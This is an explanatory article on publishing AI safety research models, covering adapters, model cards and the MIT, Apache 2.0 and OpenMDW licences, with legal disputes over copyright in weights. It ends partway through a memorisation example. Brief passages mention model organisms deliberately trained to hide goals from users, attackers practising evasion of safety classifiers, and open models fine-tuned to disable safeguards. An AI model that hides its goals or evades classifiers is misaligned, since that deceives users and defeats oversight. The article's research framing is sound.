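# Releasing open-weight models from AI safety research: what permissive licences allow and what model cards should disclose

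## What is published when a safety research model is released?

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways and how developers can prevent it. Researchers publish papers, and many also release the models, datasets and software behind them so that others can check and extend the results. They commonly upload these to a public hosting site such as the Hugging Face Hub, along with a licence and a descriptive document called a model card. The licence is often the MIT licence, a short software licence that allows nearly any use if the copyright and permission notices stay attached.

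### Weights, base models and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that calculates with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples, and their final values determine how the model responds to an input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so few safety researchers train a large model from scratch. Most instead fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, by continuing its training on a much smaller dataset chosen to change its behaviour.

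Fine-tuning can alter every weight, which produces a complete new model as large as the original. A less resource-intensive approach produces an adapter, a small file of weight changes that works only with its base model. The best-known method comes from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices in each layer. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million numbers, LoRA can represent the change as the product of two matrices, 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048, which together hold only 32,768 numbers.

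Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of its fine-tuning library uses an adapter to fine-tune a model of 1.24 billion weights, training 524,288 of them, or 0.04%. In another example, the adapter takes up about 6 MB, while the full weights can take up about 700 MB.

Anyone who downloads an adapter must also get the base model, usually from the company that made it and on that company's terms. A researcher can instead merge the adapter into the base weights and publish the result as one model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* notes that the merged file is far larger, because it contains all the base weights, and that users can no longer switch the adapter off to compare behaviour with and without it. That comparison is often the main purpose of a safety experiment. Merging also affects licensing, because publishing a merged model means redistributing somebody else's weights, while publishing only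 the adapter does not.

### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also includes the other things a user needs to run the model: the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to calculate the model's output for any input.

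People often call such models "open source", usually incorrectly. In ordinary software, the source is what a programmer would edit. The equivalent for a model is the training data and training code, which a developer would need to rerun or change the process that produced the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, defines open source as the weights plus the training data and code. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia meet that definition. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, which safety researchers can use as base models, are only open-weight.

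The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open source software licences, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which means a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers who cannot lawfully share some of their training data can still qualify if they describe in full where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses does not qualify, even if the developer publishes all the required materials.

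"Open" can refer to which files a developer releases or to the terms of their release, and writers do not always distinguish the two. BLOOM, a large model from the BigScience research collaboration, was released in 2022 with weights, data and code. Lambert lists it as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts use. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about which components a developer must release and whether any use restrictions are compatible with open source.

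Weights are very useful to safety researchers even without the training data. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that some alignment and interpretability research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which a company's paid interface does not give. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the training from the weights alone. A second team with only the weights can test whether a model behaves as its makers reported and look inside it for the cause, but cannot check which training examples produced the behaviour. This is a large gap when the model was deliberately trained to misbehave.

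Published weights also cannot be fully withdrawn. A hosting site can delete a repository, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere remain. Developers can quickly correct a mistake in a model card, but to correct one in the weights they have to publish a new version, and people may keep using the old one.

### What safety researchers release

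Five kinds of artefact come up repeatedly.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour, such as hiding a goal from its users, so they can study the behaviour and test ways to detect or remove it. The term comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way.

Red-teaming is the organised search for a system's weaknesses. Red-teaming datasets are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful output from a model. Developers use them to measure how often a model produces such output, or to train it not to.

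A safety classifier is a model, usually a small one, that labels a prompt or a response as acceptable or harmful. A developer can use it to check prompts before they reach a chatbot or responses before they reach the user.

Interpretability tools help researchers inspect what happens inside a model between input and output. Some are only software, but others include trained components with their own weights, which are fitted to one model and are of little use with any other.

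Some safety research models are trained on data from which their developers have removed dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a 2025 result in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge through fine-tuning as protections added after training did. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Releases like this are informative only if outsiders can attack the model themselves, which requires the weights.

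A red-teaming dataset is hazardous because of the text itself, which anyone can read. A classifier is fairly harmless on its own, but an attacker with a copy can practise evading it in private, and its training set may consist of other people's conversations.

### Inside a repository

Each model on the Hugging Face Hub has a repository, which is a folder with a public page and a version history. Most of the files in a typical repository are for software, with two or three meant for people to read.

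| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` or `adapter_model.safetensors` | The full weights, or the adapter alone |
| `config.json` or `adapter_config.json` | Settings needed to load the file; for an adapter, normally also the name of its base model |
| Tokenizer files | The rules for cutting text into units |
| `README.md` | The model card, with a metadata header at the top |
| `LICENSE` | The full text of the licence |
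| `.eval_results/` (optional) | Test scores in a standard format |
| A notebook (optional) | Example code for running or fine-tuning the model |

Safetensors is a file format that stores numbers and cannot run code. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends it over the older format based on Python's pickle utility, which has known security weaknesses. Datasets normally have their own repositories, each with a dataset card and a licence entry, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* explains. Training and evaluation code is often kept separately on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. A single research project may therefore have three or four repositories, which may not all carry the same licence.

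The metadata header is a few lines of structured text that software can parse. For a fine-tuned model it might look like this:

```
license: mit
base_model: username/base-model
datasets:
  - username/dataset
```

The site uses these lines to build the model's public page, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. The page shows the licence and the base model and links to the datasets. The site also works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a quantized version (one with its numbers rounded to save memory). Developers whose licence is not on the standard list can enter "other" and link to its text.

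The `license` line is the licence label, which may not match the licence text in the `LICENSE` file. Most visitors see the label, and the site's search filters use it.

A licence is a legal instrument in which the rights holder sets out what recipients may do with the files and on what conditions. In the model card, the developer describes the model, how it was made, what it is for and where it fails. A sentence in the card such as "for research use only" states the developer's intent, and whether it binds anyone depends on whether the licence incorporates it. The MIT licence doesn't describe the model it covers, which could be a harmless classifier or a deliberately deceptive chatbot. Someone who reads only the licence may learn that they are allowed to put the model into a product, but not that there are strong reasons against doing so.

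A model can also be published without a card, according to Hugging Face's language-model course. The company's fine-tuning library automatically writes a card with a few entries filled in when a researcher saves an adapter, so a `README.md` file does not prove that a person wrote any documentation.

### Where the model card came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages with test results broken down by group. The researchers, most of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They were responding to findings that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others. These errors were discovered only after companies had put the systems to use, because the documentation, where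 any existed, contained little information about performance. The paper compares model cards to the datasheets used in the electronics industry, and its proposed entry on unsuitable uses follows the example of warning labels on food and toys.

They suggested nine headings:

1. Model Details: who developed the model, when, which version and type, how they trained it, where to find the paper, how to cite it, the licence, and whom to contact.
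2. Intended Use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance might vary.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the thresholds for decisions, and the method of estimating variation.
5. Evaluation Data: the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing.
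6. Training Data: the same information for the training set, where possible.
7. Quantitative Analyses: results for each factor alone, and for factors in combination, such as age together with sex.
8. Ethical Considerations.
9. Caveats and Recommendations.

Two of these entries, licence and training data, matter a good deal for safety releases. The licence is one of nine prompts under Model Details, and the paper's guidance on it amounts to "License information can be provided." Training data has its own heading, but the paper accepts that developers may be unable to give the details and asks, as a minimum, for the distribution of the relevant factors in the data. That was a reasonable concession to companies with proprietary datasets, but it meant that the card was weakest from the beginning on training data, which now causes most of the legal trouble.

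"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The second is a direct forerunner of today's safety classifiers, which the paper's nine headings fit well. The headings fit a model organism less well, because its developers want it to fail, and breaking its results down by demographic group would miss what a user most needs to know. Mitchell and colleagues did not present their list as complete and expected developers to adapt it to the model. Hugging Face still cites the paper in its shorter list of what a card should describe, which covers the model, its intended uses and limitations, the training parameters, the datasets and the evaluation results.

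### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether they may put a permissive licence on a model built from restricted material. A safety model typically combines a company's base model with a fine-tuning dataset assembled by other people, which may include text from another company's chatbot. Each of these can have its own conditions. The dataset may have a share-alike licence, which requires adaptations to carry the same terms, or no licence at all. The chatbot's provider may forbid distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The researcher then uploads the result with `license: mit` in the header. Defenders of this practice argue that the weights are not a copy of the dataset, and that a model nobody else can freely use is of little value to science. Critics object that researchers cannot grant rights they never had, and that the people who collected the data had reasons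 for their conditions.

The other dispute is over releasing models that are harmful by design. If a model organism's makers keep it private, nobody else can check their claims about it, but once it is public, anyone can use it for any purpose. Both sides can cite the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which noted that people had already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. One reading is that another misbehaving model from a research group adds very little marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what would exist without it. Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions, each acceptable on its own, can accumulate into a large one.

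Some researchers take a middle course, the gated release, in which users must identify themselves or accept terms before downloading the files. Hugging Face recommends it for models with dual-use concerns, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Gating slows access and gives the researchers a list of names, but it controls only the original repository. Any approved user who uploads the weights elsewhere without a gate makes them available to everyone.

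## What does the MIT licence permit and require when it is applied to weights?

Researchers who release a gated model under the MIT licence expressly allow approved users to republish the weights without the gate. The licence has fewer than 200 words and consists of a grant of permission, one condition and a disclaimer. Lawyers have long experience applying it to source code but much less applying it to weights.

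### The grant

The MIT licence opens with a copyright line giving the year and the owner's name. In *MIT License*, the reference copy published by the licence catalogue SPDX, the next sentence gives permission "free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy" to deal in the Software without restriction. This includes the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell copies, and the words "including without limitation" show that the list is not exhaustive. "Free of charge" means that the recipient pays nothing for the permission, and does not stop the recipient from charging others.

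Most things people do with weights fall under one of these verbs. Running a model for any purpose is use, and nobody has to report it. Fine-tuning is modification. To a software developer, "merge" means combining one program's code with another's, but the word also suits folding an adapter into its base model or averaging several models' weights. Anybody may sell copies of the files, or sell access to the model through a website without sharing the files. People who improve the weights do not have to publish the new version or describe the changes.

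Some developers come to regret choosing a licence as permissive as MIT. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own chips, decided in late 2026 to move all its code from MIT to the GPL, a share-alike licence. According to It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, people had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal copies and published it without credit, or had rewritten it with AI tools to hide where it came from. MIT lets people take code as long as they include the notice when they publish copies, but the project evidently found that too little protection.

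A modified version can also carry different terms, as Hugging Face's summary of the licence states. A research group could fine-tune MIT-licensed weights and release the result for non-commercial use only. Lawyers disagree about how the original material inside the new release is then licensed. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation discussed a similar case on the Open Source Initiative's licence review list. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) argued that a developer who includes somebody else's MIT component cannot replace its licence, because MIT gives permission directly to everyone who obtains a copy. Pamela Chestek, an open source lawyer, replied that MIT also allows sublicensing, and that a sublicensor can pass on fewer rights than it received. Dolan answered that a narrower sublicence does not limit the original owner's direct offer.

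In ordinary software, the original work and the MIT-licensed additions usually sit in separate files, so a recipient can see which terms apply to which. The same is true of an adapter and its base model. In a fully fine-tuned model, each weight results from both the original and the later training, so nobody can separate out the MIT-licensed part. A recipient who wants to avoid the new terms has to go back to the base model.

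### Whether weights are "Software"

The permission covers "this software and associated documentation files", which the licence calls "the Software". A model card is documentation, so a release under MIT normally lets others copy and rewrite the card. Weights fit the definition less easily. US copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result, and a file of numbers doesn't obviously contain either. Dolan compared a model release to an application shipped with a database full of numbers. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, likewise classes weights with data in its Model Openness Framework. It recommends a Creative Commons licence for model cards and other documents.

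If a repository holds only weights, their settings and an MIT text, a court would probably read "Software" to include the weights, because otherwise the licence would cover almost nothing. The licence's scope is less clear when the repository also contains code. DeepSeek, for example, originally published the code for its V3 model under MIT and the weights under its own licence, as participants noted in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Anyone who saw only the MIT file could have wrongly assumed that it covered the weights.

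Replacing "software" with "model weights" in the licence produces a text that does not match SPDX's template for MIT, which sets out the wording that may vary. The template accepts "this source file" in place of the usual phrase but has no alternative for weights. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data transfer tool curl, slightly reworded his project's MIT text in about 2002. SPDX later gave the result its own name and identifier, and he now strongly discourages anyone else from doing the same (Stenberg, 2026, *OSI approved the curl license*). A researcher can instead leave the licence unchanged and state in the model card that it covers the weights, the tokenizer files and the code.

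### The notice, and what happens when someone drops it

The MIT licence requires only that all copies or "substantial portions" of the Software include the copyright notice and the permission notice, meaning the owner's copyright line and the text of the licence. A credit such as "based on Model X" does not meet this condition, and neither does `license: mit` in the metadata, so a missing `LICENSE` file matters. A group that fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model and publishes the full weights should include the base developer's notice alongside its own.

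Courts have not established what counts as a substantial portion of a set of weights. An exact copy clearly qualifies. A quantized or fine-tuned version still derives its numbers from the original, so a careful publisher would keep the notice. An adapter contains none of the base model's numbers, and neither does a model distilled from its outputs, so the notice requirement probably does not apply to either, though including the notice with an adapter takes almost no effort.

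The MIT licence's notice condition applies to copies, so it has little effect on a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The company should keep the notice with its own files, but its customers receive no copy and have no right under the licence to learn which model they are using.

The leading US case on dropped notices is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen's open source software for controlling model trains used the Artistic License, which allowed copying provided that people kept the authors' notices and identified their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names or copyright notices. The trial court refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continued, because it regarded the matter as a possible breach of contract. In August 2008 the Court of Appeals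 for the Federal Circuit vacated that decision. It held that the words "provided that" made the requirements conditions of the permission, so anyone who ignored them was copying without permission and could be liable for copyright infringement.

The distinction determines what the owner can win. Contract damages usually compensate for financial loss, which is hard to show for something the owner gives away. Copyright law offers injunctions and, for works registered in time, damages set by statute. The MIT licence grants its rights "subject to the following conditions", which is at least as clear as the wording in *Jacobsen*, so a US court would probably treat its notice requirement in the same way. With weights, the owner would also have to show that copyright protects them, which is disputed. Winning the argument does not guarantee a large award either. Jacobsen failed to get a preliminary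 injunction when the case went back to the trial court, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 in a 2010 settlement.

US law has a separate rule against removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a copy of a work. It applies only if the person removing the information knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. Programmers relied on the rule in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about AI coding tools trained on open source code. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of DMCA CMI Removal Claim* explains that the appeal court rejected the claim because the tools' output consisted of new works that had never contained the information. The court declined to consider whether the companies had removed notices from the code they used for training. Somebody who downloads a model, deletes the `LICENSE` file and uploads the same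 weights would have a weaker defence, because the notice accompanied the copy they downloaded.

### The disclaimer

The licence's final paragraph, in capitals, provides the Software "as is". The researchers give no warranty that it is of saleable quality, suits any particular purpose, or infringes nobody's rights. The last exclusion matters most for weights. If a group fine-tuned a model on a dataset it had no right to use, it has made no promise about that to people who download the model, and they bear the risk if the dataset's owner objects.

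The paragraph also excludes liability for damage arising from the Software or its use. This can help protect the researchers against claims from people who took the files under the licence. It gives them little protection against people who never agreed to the exclusion, such as a third party harmed by a misbehaving model or an author whose writing the researchers trained on. National law sets further limits. In England, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

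### What the licence leaves out

The MIT text contains no express patent licence. Some US lawyers argue that it implies one, because "use" and "sell" are also terms of patent law, but a company could in principle publish a model under MIT while holding a patent on the method of running it. The text does not mention trademarks either, so someone who fine-tunes a company's model gets no permission to market the result under the company's brand.

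Rights in the training data are a larger omission for safety researchers. Dolan made the general point that a provider can grant only the rights it holds or can pass through. A researcher who trained on other people's conversations cannot give the public permission to reproduce them under any licence. The MIT licence also does not require anyone to publish the training data or code, so an MIT-licensed model can fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

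The MIT licence contains no terms about a model's outputs. It therefore does not stop a user from selling the text a model produces or training a competing model on it. A developer who wants to forbid distillation needs different terms. The licence also has no clause on withdrawal and does not include the word "irrevocable", but revoking permission from the thousands of people who already had the weights would be hard in practice.

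### Apache 2.0

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that fills several of these gaps. It covers a "Work", defined broadly enough to include more than program code, though the definition still assumes a work of authorship. Its copyright and patent permissions are expressly perpetual and irrevocable, apart from a provision on patent lawsuits. Each contributor licenses the patents that their own contribution would otherwise infringe. A university laboratory that releases a fine-tuned model under Apache 2.0 may therefore be licensing some of the university's patents, and the university's legal office may want to know beforehand. The licence does not affect patents held by outsiders.

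Under the defensive provision on lawsuits, a recipient who sues somebody, claiming that the Work infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that Work. The recipient keeps the copyright permission, though Dolan notes that some other open source licences end both.

Apache 2.0 has more conditions than MIT. Anyone who distributes the Work must include the licence, keep the relevant notices and mark the files they changed. If the original includes a `NOTICE` file, they must also pass on its attributions. A programmer can mark changes to a source file with a comment at the top, but a weights file has no visible place for one, and full fine-tuning can change every number in it. The sensible equivalent is a statement in the model card, and in the file's metadata if possible, that names the base model and describes the further training. Apache 2.0 also expressly withholds trademark rights, except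 as needed to describe where the Work came from.

### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation and several technology companies developed OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) in 2025 as a permissive licence for models. Version 1.1 followed on 28 May 2026. The licence covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their parameters, and the data, documentation and software provided with them. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Anyone who distributes any of the materials must keep the licence and the applicable notices but does not have to state changes. The licence does not restrict outputs.

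When submitting version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval, Dolan reported that academic researchers had found it complicated to work out which licence applied to which part of a model release. A single licence for everything is convenient for a small research group, but the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* explains that it does not override the licences on material the group took from elsewhere. A group that fine-tunes an Apache 2.0 model therefore still has to follow Apache 2.0.

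Reviewers objected mainly to the clause on lawsuits. Under version 1.1, a recipient who starts a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or a copyright loses all rights under the licence. Version 1.0 applied this only to patents. A writer who found passages from her books in a model and sued its developer over the weights could continue the case and claim damages, but she would lose her permission to use the model. Chestek thought this unfair to an innocent owner, because copyright infringement, unlike patent infringement, requires the other side to have copied something. Dolan replied that nobody should exploit a model while asking a court to declare it unlawful, and that a wronged developer would not want to keep using it.

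Dolan's reply is persuasive for someone who wants to build a product on the model. It is less persuasive for an author who needs to run the model to show that it reproduces her work, although a court can order the developer to provide evidence. A claim about a particular output triggers the clause only if the plaintiff also argues that the materials themselves infringe.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, pointed out that the licence does not define a single release, so he could not tell what "Model Materials" covers when a developer publishes related files in different places. A lawsuit over one model might end permission to use documentation about another. A safety project with separate repositories for its model, dataset and code could reduce this uncertainty by listing which files belong to the release.

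OpenMDW is still uncommon. The project itself counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August 2026 (*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, 2026). NVIDIA is the most prominent adopter, and Dolan listed 19 of its models under version 1.1.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese company Rakuten published a large language model, Rakuten AI 3.0, under Apache 2.0 on 17 March 2026. Rakuten (2026) presented it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and as part of a government-backed development programme. Its model card gives general credit to "the best from the open-source community". KOCPC, a technology blog, reported that the configuration file listed the model type as DeepSeek V3, and that the two models had the same number of layers and the same internal dimensions. The blog also alleged that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence and later added a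 `NOTICE` file.

The evidence for a DeepSeek base is fairly strong. Rakuten gives the total size as 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and both figures match DeepSeek V3. A configuration file identifies a model's design, and another developer could train new weights on the same design, but training a model of that size from scratch is far more expensive than fine-tuning one. The allegation about the deleted licence remains unconfirmed.

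If Rakuten did start from MIT-licensed weights, it was free to license its own version under Apache 2.0. It would have breached the MIT licence by distributing the weights without DeepSeek's copyright line and the MIT text. Adding a `NOTICE` file that contained both would correct that for later copies, but a bare acknowledgement would not.

The result also depends on which version of DeepSeek V3 Rakuten used. DeepSeek released the first weights in December 2024 under its own licence, and the improved version in March 2025 under MIT, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported. Someone who built on the earlier weights would have to follow DeepSeek's licence, and keeping an MIT notice would not be enough.

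### Modified MIT and Cursor's Composer 2

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence, which reproduces the MIT text and adds one requirement. A commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot kept this kind of requirement for Kimi K2.5, with the same thresholds according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

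Moonshot's addition changes the MIT licence more than it appears to. MIT's condition applies only when a developer handles copies, and a text file satisfies it. Moonshot's requirement applies to use, so it covers even a company that never gives its customers the weights. It also applies to later versions of the model. A safety group will never approach the thresholds itself, but if it fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 and labels the result `license: mit`, it may mislead a large company that adopts the model. SPDX gave curl a separate identifier for edits that left the licence, in Stenberg's words, "in essence" still MIT, whereas Moonshot's addition changes what some users have to do.

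The requirement became the subject of a public dispute in March 2026, when the coding software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer intercepted the software's network traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed within hours that it had built on Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. The company said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reported.

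The ordinary MIT licence would not have required Cursor to tell its customers anything, since Cursor sold access and did not distribute the weights. Moonshot's terms probably required it to tell them. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* inferred this from Cursor's valuation of $29.3 billion, but the threshold is based on revenue. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is four times the threshold. The requirement extends to derivatives, so the amount of further training makes no difference.

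In its official response, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and did not accuse it of a breach. Moonshot explained that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting provider, under "an authorized commercial partnership". A rights holder can agree separate terms with a particular customer, and those may have replaced the duty to display the name, though it is unclear from the statement whether they did. If the duty still applied, a court would have to decide whether it was a condition of the permission, as in *Jacobsen*, or a promise that Moonshot could enforce only as a contract.

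### Permissions and conditions compared

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | "Software" and its documentation | A "Work" of authorship | Models, parameters and the data, documents and code provided with them |
| Run, fine-tune, merge, sell copies or access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a modified version private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put other terms on one's own changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
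| Keep the licence text and notices when distributing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark changed files | No | Yes | No |
| Pass on the attributions in a `NOTICE` file | No separate duty | Yes, if the original has one | No separate duty, but applicable notices must stay |
| Express patent licence | No | Yes, from each contributor | Yes |
| Trademark licence | None stated | Expressly withheld, with a narrow exception | None stated |
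| Terms on outputs | None | None | Expressly unrestricted |
| Effect of suing over the licensed material | None stated | A patent suit ends the patent licence | A patent or copyright suit ends all rights, unless it answers an earlier suit |
| Duty to publish training data or code | No | No | No |
| Warranty that the material infringes no rights | No | No | No |

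## Are weights protected by copyright, and can they contain other people's works?

The MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW licences all depend on the publisher having rights in the weights, and it is uncertain whether developers have any. The same weights may also contain copyrighted text, images or music that belong to somebody else and that users can recover, in which case the developer's permission is not enough.

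### Human authorship in the United States

The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human created it. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by applying to register a picture with his AI system named as the author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). That left the ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

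Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture without any creative contribution from him, so the court did not need to decide how much human involvement is enough for copyright. Training a model involves a good deal of human work, since engineers choose the architecture, collect and clean the data, set the learning rate and decide when to stop. But they don't choose the value of any individual weight, because the training algorithm calculates it.

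In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford conclude that weights are largely uncopyrightable in the United States, which makes it unclear whether a model licence has anything to license. *Feist v. Rural* (1991) supports their conclusion. In that case, the Supreme Court denied copyright to telephone directory listings and held that effort alone does not earn protection, so the cost of a training run is irrelevant. The Copyright Act also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, and weights look a lot like part of a method for calculating a response.

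Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* sets out a reasonable case that copyright protects weights, along with the weaknesses of that case. A compiled computer program is also a long string of numbers that no human can read, and copyright protects it. However, a compiler translates source code that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the compiled program. If any human expression survives training in a similar way, it is mostly that of the people who wrote the training data.

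A better argument is that the engineers are authors because they control the whole process, much as a photographer is the author of a picture that the camera records. But a photographer has a fair idea of what the picture will look like, while engineers often cannot predict what training will produce or interpret the numbers afterwards. Some scholars would call such a result authorless.

### Europe and the database right

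EU law raises a further obstacle. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a 2010 case about software interfaces that expression is not original where its technical function dictates it. Wolters Kluwer considers this the hardest objection to overcome, because each weight can be expressed only as a particular number. UK law may be more generous, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. But it is unclear whether this provision covers a file of weights, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

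Developers in the EU may have a different right, which does not require an author or originality. The Database Directive of 1996 lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or re-using a substantial part of it for 15 years. The maker must be based in the EU and have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. A university in Munich might therefore have this right in its weights, but an American company would not.

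The first condition is that the weights are a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. Software can look up any single weight. But in a 2004 case about football fixtures, the Court of Justice said that items are independent only if people can separate them without destroying their value. It later took a broader view and accepted that a topographical map can be a database, because information taken from it may be valuable to somebody. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights qualify on this basis. The comparison isn't very convincing, since a cyclist can use the position of one path from a map, but a single weight is useless to anyone without the rest.

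The investment requirement is also a problem, even though training costs so much. In a dispute over horse-racing data, the Court of Justice counted money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating it. Training appears to create the weights, so its cost may not count. Wolters Kluwer argues that the weights represent information that already existed in the training data, and that training organises it. A court could accept this, but only by stretching "collecting" to include calculating billions of new values.

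If the database right did apply to weights, licences would be considerably stronger in Europe. Somebody who fine-tuned a European group's model and published the full weights would probably be re-using a substantial part of the original, so the group could enforce its licence conditions without relying on copyright. Fine-tuning might also start a new 15-year term of protection. Unlike OpenMDW, the MIT text does not mention database rights, but its permission to deal in the Software "without restriction" is probably broad enough to include them.

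### What an MIT grant does if there is no copyright

If a developer has no rights in its weights, anyone may copy, fine-tune and sell them without permission, so the MIT grant gives people nothing they lacked. The notice requirement also loses its force, because the reasoning in *Jacobsen* applies only where copying without permission infringes copyright. A company could delete the notice and still distribute the weights.

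The licence is still worth including. It applies to the repository's code and documentation, which people usually wrote and copyright protects. It also covers any right in the weights that a country recognises now or a court recognises later, and a developer who has publicly permitted copying would struggle to sue over it. People who download the model can therefore rely on the permission without working out whether they need it.

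Uncertainty about whether copyright protects weights harms a permissive licensor much less than a restrictive one. If weights are not protected, a safety group that chose MIT loses its right to insist on credit, while a developer that wants to prohibit commercial use, or anything else, may be able to enforce the prohibition only through a contract.

### Whether contract can fill the gap

A contract does not require the developer to own the material, but it does require the user to agree. Having users click to accept the terms of a gated release provides much better evidence of agreement than including a `LICENSE` file they may never have opened. People who get the weights from an unofficial copy have not agreed to anything with the developer, even if the first user did.

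US courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict the copying of material that copyright does not protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM with terms that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for a fee. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the appeals court enforced the terms because they bound only the buyer. However, the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. In 2022, another appeals court applied that rule against Genius, a lyrics website that accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley expect such decisions to weaken model licences too.

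European law gives contracts more scope. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, though national law may. A European developer could therefore enforce a clear promise against someone who had made it. Under the MIT licence, the only promise would be to keep a notice, and a court would be unlikely to award much money for breaking it.

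### The Linux kernel as a model

A model memorises training text or images when it retains them closely enough to reproduce them. This matters more for a published model than for one kept on a company's own servers, because if the weights are legally a copy of a memorised work, whoever uploads them distributes that copy and everyone who downloads them makes another.

As an extreme example, Michael Bommarito trained a model of five million parameters in 2024 to memorise and output the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, which dates from 1994. He published the weights on Hugging Face and the training pipeline on GitHub, both under MIT. The kernel is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a share-alike licence that also requires distributors to make the source code available. He described the model in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's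 forum, while the organisation was drafting its Open Source AI Definition.

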